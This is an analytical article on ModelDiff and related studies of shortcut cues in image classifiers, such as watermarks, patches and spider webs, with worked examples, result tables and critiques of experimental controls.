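The aim is to find a change to the input that clearly and consistently alters the predictions of networks from one recipe but hardly affects those from the other. By itself, this would be too easy, because a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the pixels can often do it. *ModelDiff* therefore also requires that the cue occurs naturally in the data and means something to people. A program cannot search for such cues directly, so the method starts from the datamodels:

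1. Fit a datamodel for every test image under each recipe, and divide each list of weights by its length (the square root of the sum of their squares).
2. For each test image, remove from recipe A's list the part that points in the same direction as recipe B's list. The rest is the residual datamodel.
3. Run principal component analysis on the residuals of all the test images. Each direction it finds is a weighted combination of training images that matters under A but much less under B.
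4. Collect the test images whose residuals align best with a direction, and look for a feature they share.
5. Insert that feature into other images and compare the responses of networks from both recipes.

If a and b are the two normalised lists for one test image, the residual is

r = a − (a·b)b

Suppose there are only two training images, with weights of (0.8, 0.6) under recipe A and (1, 0) under recipe B. Both vectors already have length 1 and their dot product a·b is 0.8, so the shared part is (0.8, 0) and the residual is (0, 0.6), which leaves only the second training image. If that image is a black-and-white cat and the test image is a black-and-white dog, the colouring is a reasonable guess for the cue.

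The same calculation in the other direction gives (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48), which also has length 0.6. The two residuals always have equal length, so their length shows how much the recipes differ on an image but not which recipe relies more on shortcuts.

Before looking at any pictures, the researchers check that a direction separates the recipes by comparing how much of the variation in each set of datamodels lies along it. In the example, the direction (0, 1) accounts for 0.6² = 0.36 of the variation in A's list and none in B's. They prove that, if the datamodels were exact, including each training image more or less often according to its weight in this direction would change A's outputs more than B's. How much more depends on the difference between these two fractions.

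Normalising discards the overall size of the effects. If the weights on two training images are (2, 1) under one recipe and (4, 1) under the other, the second image changes the margin by the same amount in both. After normalisation, its weights are 0.45 and 0.24, so it seems to matter more under the first recipe. A direction can therefore point to a cue that models trained with either recipe rely on equally in absolute terms, which is one reason to test the cue afterwards.

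Guessing the cue takes some judgement. The researchers compared each group with random images of the same class and looked for training images that influenced the group far more under one recipe than under the other. They also used CLIP to find words that fit a group better than they fit the dataset. For one group of Waterbirds images, the words included "yellow", "canary" and "lemon".

The method is expensive. It took 50,000 networks per recipe for CIFAR-10 and for Waterbirds, and 120,000 for Living17. A tenth of that might be enough, since Waterbirds datamodels fitted to 5,000 networks had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with those fitted to 50,000. (Cosine similarity is the product a·b for lists of length 1, so identical directions score 1.)

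The computation would be hard to justify if comparing predictions worked as well. To check this, the researchers removed all test images on which models trained with the two recipes usually made different predictions, then repeated the analysis. The directions hardly changed on Living17 and CIFAR-10, where the new ones had a similarity of at least 0.998 to the originals. On Waterbirds, the similarity was 0.98 for one direction and 0.74 for the other. Models trained with different recipes can therefore make the same prediction while depending on different training images, and comparing their accuracy would not reveal this.

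### High and low SGD noise

In the SGD case study, *ModelDiff* compares two ways of training a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. The high-noise recipe starts with a learning rate of 0.1 and uses batches of 256, and its networks reach 93% accuracy. Networks trained with the low-noise recipe, which uses a learning rate of 0.02 and batches of 1,024, reach 89%. The initial ratio of learning rate to batch size is therefore 20 times as high in the high-noise recipe.

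In the residuals of the low-noise networks, the researchers found a group of two-coloured dogs, but the CIFAR-10 images were too small for them to tell what else these dogs had in common. The training images that influenced this group mainly under low noise included black-and-white objects from other classes. Another group consisted of trucks seen from the front, with a prominent rectangular cabin and cargo area. The training images that influenced these trucks included high-contrast rectangles in the background.

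The researchers made a patch for each suspected cue, added it to the test images and averaged its effect over all the images and 500 networks per recipe. A black-and-white patch 6 pixels wide raised the average confidence in "dog" by 14 percentage points in the low-noise networks and by 9 in the high-noise ones. An 8-pixel-wide pattern of two high-contrast rectangles raised confidence in "truck" by 7 points in the low-noise networks and by 2 in the high-noise ones. In both cases, larger patches widened the gap between the recipes.

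Chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain these results. Even if the response had a standard deviation of 5 points across networks, the difference between two averages of 500 networks would have a standard error of only 0.3 points. With five networks per recipe, the standard error would be 3.2 points, too large to detect a 5-point difference reliably.

The datamodels of high-noise networks were more similar to those of narrower high-noise networks than to those of low-noise networks with the same architecture. This suggests that the training settings affected how the networks used the training data more than the change in width did.

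### Augmentation and pre-training

The augmentation study compared ResNet-18s trained on Living17 with and without random crops and horizontal flips. Augmentation raised accuracy from about 81% to 89%, but it made the networks more sensitive to two cues. Overlaying a spider web on the whole image at 30% opacity raised confidence in "spider" by 11 points with augmentation and 1 point without. Yellow polka dots raised confidence in "salamander" by 14 points with augmentation and 2 points without.

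Random cropping seems to be responsible. When the researchers lowered the minimum crop from the whole image to 8% of it, networks became more sensitive to both patterns. This fits Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's finding that random crops lower shape bias. The web is the more harmful cue because it is a shortcut, since a spider can also sit on a leaf, whereas yellow spots are a core feature of some salamanders.

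To study pre-training, the researchers compared ResNet-50s trained on Waterbirds from scratch with others pre-trained on ImageNet. A yellow square 40 pixels wide raised confidence in "landbird" by 12 points in the networks trained from scratch and lowered it slightly in the pre-trained ones. The researchers also cut about 300 human faces out of ImageNet images and pasted them into the background, without covering the bird. The faces raised confidence in "landbird" by up to 4 points in the pre-trained networks and had no significant effect in those trained from scratch. Pre-trained ResNet-18s responded much like pre-trained ResNet-50s, so the result does not depend on one network size.

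However, the networks trained from scratch performed very poorly, with an average accuracy of 63.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 5.7%, compared with 89.1% and 63.9% after pre-training. More than three quarters of the Waterbirds images show landbirds, so a classifier that always predicted "landbird" would have had a higher average accuracy than these networks. They may have used yellow because they had learned little about birds. The learning rates also differed, at 0.005 with pre-training and initially 0.01 without it.

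The sizes of all these effects are less certain than their directions, because *ModelDiff* gives different figures in different places. The table shows the change in confidence in percentage points. The first number in each pair is for the recipe that is supposed to rely more on the cue.

| Inserted cue and class | Introduction | Main text | Figure captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider web, "spider" (with / without augmentation) | 15 / 1 | 11 / 1 | 13 / 1 |
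| Polka dots, "salamander" (with / without augmentation) | – | 14 / 2 | 14 / 2 |
| Yellow square, "landbird" (from scratch / pre-trained) | 12 / −4 | 12 / a decrease | 9 / −2 |
| Human face, "landbird" (pre-trained / from scratch) | 4 / −1 | up to 4 / not significant | 3 / 0 |
| Black-and-white patch, "dog" (low / high noise) | – | 14 / 9 | 11 / 8 |
| Rectangles, "truck" (low / high noise) | 7 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 5.5 / 1.5 |

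Some of the reported numbers may be for different patch sizes or opacities. Which number is used matters for the black-and-white patch, where the gap between the recipes is 5 points in the main text but only 3 in the caption. A caption in the appendix describes the high-noise networks as more sensitive, but this is probably a mistake, since the accompanying text repeats the main result.

### How far SGD noise explains the difference

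The two CIFAR-10 recipes differ in their learning rate schedules as well as their noise. The high-noise recipe halves its learning rate every 20 epochs, while the low-noise recipe keeps its rate fixed. After 80 epochs, the high-noise recipe's learning rate would be 0.00625, and its ratio of learning rate to batch size would be only 1.25 times that of the low-noise recipe. Lowering the rate could by itself affect the result, because in the theory of Li, Wei and Ma, a network learns different patterns before and after the rate drops.

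The amount of training differs as well. The high-noise recipe takes four times as many steps per epoch and starts with a learning rate five times as high. Over an epoch, the sum of its learning rates is therefore 20 times as large, and weight decay acts 20 times as strongly. Both differences come from the ratio of learning rate to batch size, so any experiment that changes this ratio but keeps the number of epochs and the weight-decay setting fixed has the same problem. The researchers stopped training once the training loss fell below 0.01, which makes the final fit more equal, but they also set a limit of 100 epochs, so a run could end before reaching that loss.

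A fairer comparison would keep the learning-rate schedule fixed and vary only the batch size, once with the same number of steps and once with the same number of epochs.

The difference in accuracy also complicates the comparison, because the test measures confidence, and the same change in scores can change confidence by different amounts. Suppose that, on a picture of a cat, the score for "dog" is 2 below the score for "cat" in one network and 4 below it in a more accurate one, and that a patch raises the "dog" score by 2 in both. If these are the only two classes, confidence in "dog" rises by 38 points in the first network (from 12% to 50%) but by only 10 in the more accurate one (from 2% to 12%). Reporting changes in scores, or comparing networks of equal accuracy, would show whether this effect explains the gap. This effect cannot explain the augmentation results, where the more accurate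 networks were more sensitive.

The results also do not show that SGD noise moves networks from texture to shape. Low noise increased the response to both a black-and-white pattern and a rectangular shape, and the relative difference was larger for the rectangles. The appendix to *ModelDiff* describes the black-and-white patch as loosely resembling a dog's nose and the rectangles as loosely resembling windows. Both patches could therefore act as small parts of objects, which Burgert and colleagues would call local shape.

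Noses and windows may not be shortcuts either. A nose remains a good sign of a dog when the background or lighting changes, so it is a core feature. A network that labels an aeroplane "dog" because someone pasted a nose onto it has made a mistake, but the same rule may work well in ordinary photographs. The experiment would be a better test for shortcuts if it used a cue that often appears with dogs but isn't part of them, such as a lead.

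The case study also covers only cues that the low-noise networks used more. Since the residuals in the two directions have the same length, the high-noise networks must depend on some training images more than the low-noise networks do. Those images might share equally crude cues. Without a similar analysis of them, we can't conclude that reducing noise increases reliance on simple features in general.

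*ModelDiff* nevertheless presents the simplicity of the two cues as support for Li, Wei and Ma's theory, which it describes as being about how far networks memorise patterns that are easy to fit but hard to generalise. But Li, Wei and Ma argue that a small learning rate makes the network memorise patterns that are hard to fit but easy to generalise, while a large rate makes it start with the easy-to-fit ones. If the patches are easy to fit, as *ModelDiff* assumes, the theory predicts that the low-noise networks will be slower to use them.

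The theory might still apply if noses and truck windows look similar enough from image to image to be easy to memorise. But nobody measured how much these features vary, or when the networks learned them. Li, Wei and Ma provide better evidence, because they planted a 7-by-7-pixel patch in training images, designed it to be easy to memorise, and tracked the network's response to it during training.

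### What a patch test needs

A patch inserted after training can give misleading results because it covers part of the image. A 6-by-6-pixel square covers 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 image. If it hides the nose of an aeroplane, confidence in "aeroplane" falls, and the total confidence in the other classes must rise because the confidences add up to 1. Confidence in "dog" may therefore rise a little even if the patch looks nothing like a dog.

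A neutral patch helps separate this effect from that of the cue. It should have the same size, brightness and contrast as the original patch, which researchers can achieve by scrambling the original's pixels. If a scrambled patch raised confidence in "dog" by 10 points in the low-noise networks and by 5 in the high-noise ones, the cue itself would account for 4 points in both, and the apparent difference between the recipes would come from the disturbance. *ModelDiff* reports no neutral patches, so its results don't rule this out.

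Checking all the classes is also important, because a patch that raises the scores for "dog", "cat" and "horse" equally is probably a general sign of an animal. The starting image matters too, since a patch can more easily change the prediction to "dog" for an image of a cat than for an image of a truck. The class-by-class results in *ModelDiff* show that patches have the most effect on images of classes similar to the target class.

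Whether a patch test detects a shortcut can depend on where the patch is placed. In ImageNet's carton pictures, Chinese watermarks usually appear in the centre, while a web address or timestamp often appears in the bottom-right corner, according to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022). A test that placed marks only in the centre could miss a network's reliance on the corner text. The patch's size also matters, since networks tend to rely more on cues that cover more pixels, as Wolff and Wolff found.

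*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022), a study of chest X-rays, controls for disturbance without a neutral patch. Each of five diagnostic labels had its own symbol. During training, an image had an 81% chance of carrying the symbols for its correct labels, a 9% chance of carrying those for the wrong labels and a 10% chance of carrying none. Two test sets used the same kind of mark, but the symbol for a diagnosis appeared on all the X-rays with that diagnosis in one set and on all those without it in the other.

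If the symbol only hides part of the lung, accuracy should fall on both sets. If the network uses the symbol as a cue, accuracy should be high on the first set and low on the second. The unmarked X-rays provide a third comparison, because a network that depends on symbols may do badly without them. The same design would work for a patch added only after training, if researchers already know which class the patch is supposed to indicate.

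A pasted square also makes a picture look artificial, so a network might respond to the sharp border instead of the cue. Varying the opacity, as in the spider-web test, avoids the border but still produces pictures unlike any photograph. *DiG IN* (Augustin, 2024) instead uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to reveal differences between classifiers. A generated spider web can have suitable lighting and can pass behind the spider. Researchers know exactly what a pasted patch changes, but a generator may change several things at once, such as darkening the background while adding the web, which makes it harder to tell which change affected the prediction.

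### The carton watermark

The watermark on ImageNet's carton pictures is a natural test case because no researcher planted it. It typically names a carton factory or someone who works there, so it probably reflects how sellers present cartons on the web. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that none of the 50 carton images in ImageNet's validation set has such a watermark. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% of images overall. Adding a watermark to the carton images raised its accuracy on them to 88%.

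The test watermark is semi-transparent Chinese text across the middle of the image. It repeats the word for "shortcut" three times rather than copying a factory's name. They conclude that the presence of a watermark matters, not its content. They also tried other texts with the ResNet-50, and these serve as nearly neutral patches. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Text of the watermark | All classes | Cartons |
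|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.6 | +40 |
| Korean | −12.3 | +34 |
| Chinese, the numbers one to six | −6.1 | +22 |
| Japanese | −2.7 | +18 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.4 | +8 |
| English, the letters a to l | −5.5 | +4 |
| Arabic | −7.8 | +4 |

Any text affects the network's predictions, but English and Arabic text added only two to four carton predictions out of 50, while the original Chinese text added 20. The effect therefore depends a good deal on the script and the complexity of the characters, but not on the exact words. The researchers suggest that simple characters have less effect because they look less like the watermarks in the training images.

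The gain on cartons is good evidence of the shortcut, because a watermark that only disturbed the image should not make cartons easier to recognise. The loss over all classes is harder to interpret. The Chinese watermark raised the ResNet-50's average confidence in "carton" across all images from 0.07% to 7.6%, while accuracy fell by 26.7 points. Most of the lost accuracy therefore seems to come from images being mistaken for classes other than carton.

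Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested ResNet-50s from several training recipes in the same way. All figures in the next table are percentages or percentage points.

| Training recipe | Accuracy without watermark | Change, all classes | Change, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 |
| Self-supervised (MoCo v3), last layer trained on labels | 74.6 | −20.7 | +44 |
| Stylised images | 60.1 | −17.3 | +52 |
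| Mixup (blends pairs of images) | 76.1 | −18.6 | +38 |
| Cutout (blanks out part of each image) | 77.0 | −18.0 | +32 |
| AugMix (blends altered copies of an image) | 77.5 | −16.8 | +36 |
| CutMix | 78.5 | −14.8 | +22 |

The network trained on stylised images lost less accuracy overall than the standard one, which suggests it relies less on the watermark, but it gained more on cartons, which suggests the opposite. Small differences in the carton column mean little, because each image counts for two points and the table gives only one network per recipe. The nine-image difference between the standard network and CutMix is more substantial.

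Even that result depends on which layers the recipe affects. When the researchers froze a standard network and retrained only its last layer, the carton gain was 30 points with ordinary images and 32 with CutMix. CutMix therefore seems to reduce reliance on the watermark only when it can change the network's features, but one network per recipe is too few to be sure.

Changing the training images gives more direct evidence of where the response comes from. In the same last-layer experiment, Li, Evtimov and colleagues added random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, in varying sizes and positions, to training images from all classes, so a watermark became a less reliable sign of a carton. After this change, the watermark lowered accuracy over all classes by 5.8 points instead of 25.4 and raised it on cartons by 14 points instead of 30, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 76%. The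 frozen layers could still detect the watermark, but the last layer gave it less weight.

### Other classes that respond to watermarks

If most of the errors the watermark causes are not "carton" predictions, other classes should also respond to it. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) found in *Mark My Words* that other classes do. They added random seven-character strings to 998 ImageNet pictures, using Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and Arabic numerals in turn. The strings appeared at random positions, always fully visible, so the test did not depend on one location or one text.

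The researchers measured how well each class score in 20 pre-trained networks separated the marked pictures from the unmarked ones. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen marked picture gets a higher score for the class than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A value of 0.5 means no response, and 1 means every marked picture scores higher than every unmarked one.

Chinese characters produced much higher values than the other scripts. The classes that responded to Latin text, Hindi text or numerals included "web site" and "book jacket", which normally contain writing. Chinese text also affected classes not obviously associated with writing, such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". It lowered the scores of some classes, so the networks also used the absence of a watermark as evidence. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to the characters.

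These numbers do not show that 285 classes have a harmful shortcut, because a class score can rise consistently and still be too far below the highest score to change the prediction. AUC measures the shift relative to the usual spread of scores between pictures. If the scores follow a bell curve and a watermark raises them by one standard deviation, the AUC is about 0.76, whether or not any prediction changes. Counting changed predictions would complement the AUC.

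The other scripts are a useful control for the presence of text, but Chinese characters also have more strokes and finer detail. Scrambled strokes with the same amount of detail would be a stricter comparison. The effect also appears for unrelated classes such as brooms and safes, which suggests a learned association, but finding watermarks in the training images of each class would be stronger evidence.

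Bykov and colleagues also tested whether the response persists after transfer to a new task. They froze a DenseNet-161 and trained a new last layer on Caltech256. The new classes also responded to Chinese characters. Leaving out the 0.5% of the network's features that were most sensitive to the watermark in a patch test greatly reduced this response, and the researchers could leave out up to 10% without a significant loss of accuracy.

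### Recent tests with inserted cues

Whether a word inserted into an image affects a network can depend on the network's pre-training. *SwordBench* (2026) uses ten ImageNet classes, including tractor, goldfish and church. Each image used to train the final classifier was watermarked with its class name to make the classifier more sensitive to the text. The test images carried the name of a different class. The wrong name substantially lowered accuracy for some pairs of classes, but it had no effect on classifiers built on DINOv2.

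DINOv2 is trained on images without captions, unlike CLIP and SigLIP, the other two networks in the comparison. Those two may learn from captions to recognise written words as names of objects, although the networks also differ in their training data. The benchmark's later experiments use pairs selected for a large drop in accuracy, so these pairs overstate the effect of a typical word.

Alavi used a more controlled set of inserted cues to test whether removing one shortcut can make another more harmful. The images are a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, and a semi-transparent watermark from a fictitious photo agency matches it in 90%. The dataset includes exact outlines of the birds, so a program can replace the background or switch the watermark on and off without changing the bird. The edits also include flips, crops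 and small colour changes as controls, since these should not affect the label.

An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, fine-tuned on these images, relied on both shortcuts. Its accuracy was 98.9% on images like the training set and 66.5% on the worst group. The table shows the effect of training that removed its reliance on one or both shortcuts. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Reliance removed | Worst-group accuracy |
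|---|---|
| None | 66.5 |
| Watermark only | 85.8 |
| Background only | 93.4 |
| Both | 98.2 |

Worst-group accuracy rose in every case, but accuracy fell in some other groups. Removing reliance on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing reliance on the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Both drops were much larger than their margins of error (0.3 and 0.4 points). The drops fit Alavi's linear model, in which a correct shortcut can offset a misleading one. A researcher who tested only one of these cues after the change would have seen an improvement and missed the new errors.

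Another edit replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label. Alavi's method, Peel, flagged this edit in its first round, along with the background and the watermark. The network did respond to all three, and it should respond to the bird. Inserting or altering a cue can show whether a classifier uses it, but deciding whether the label should change too requires knowledge of the task.
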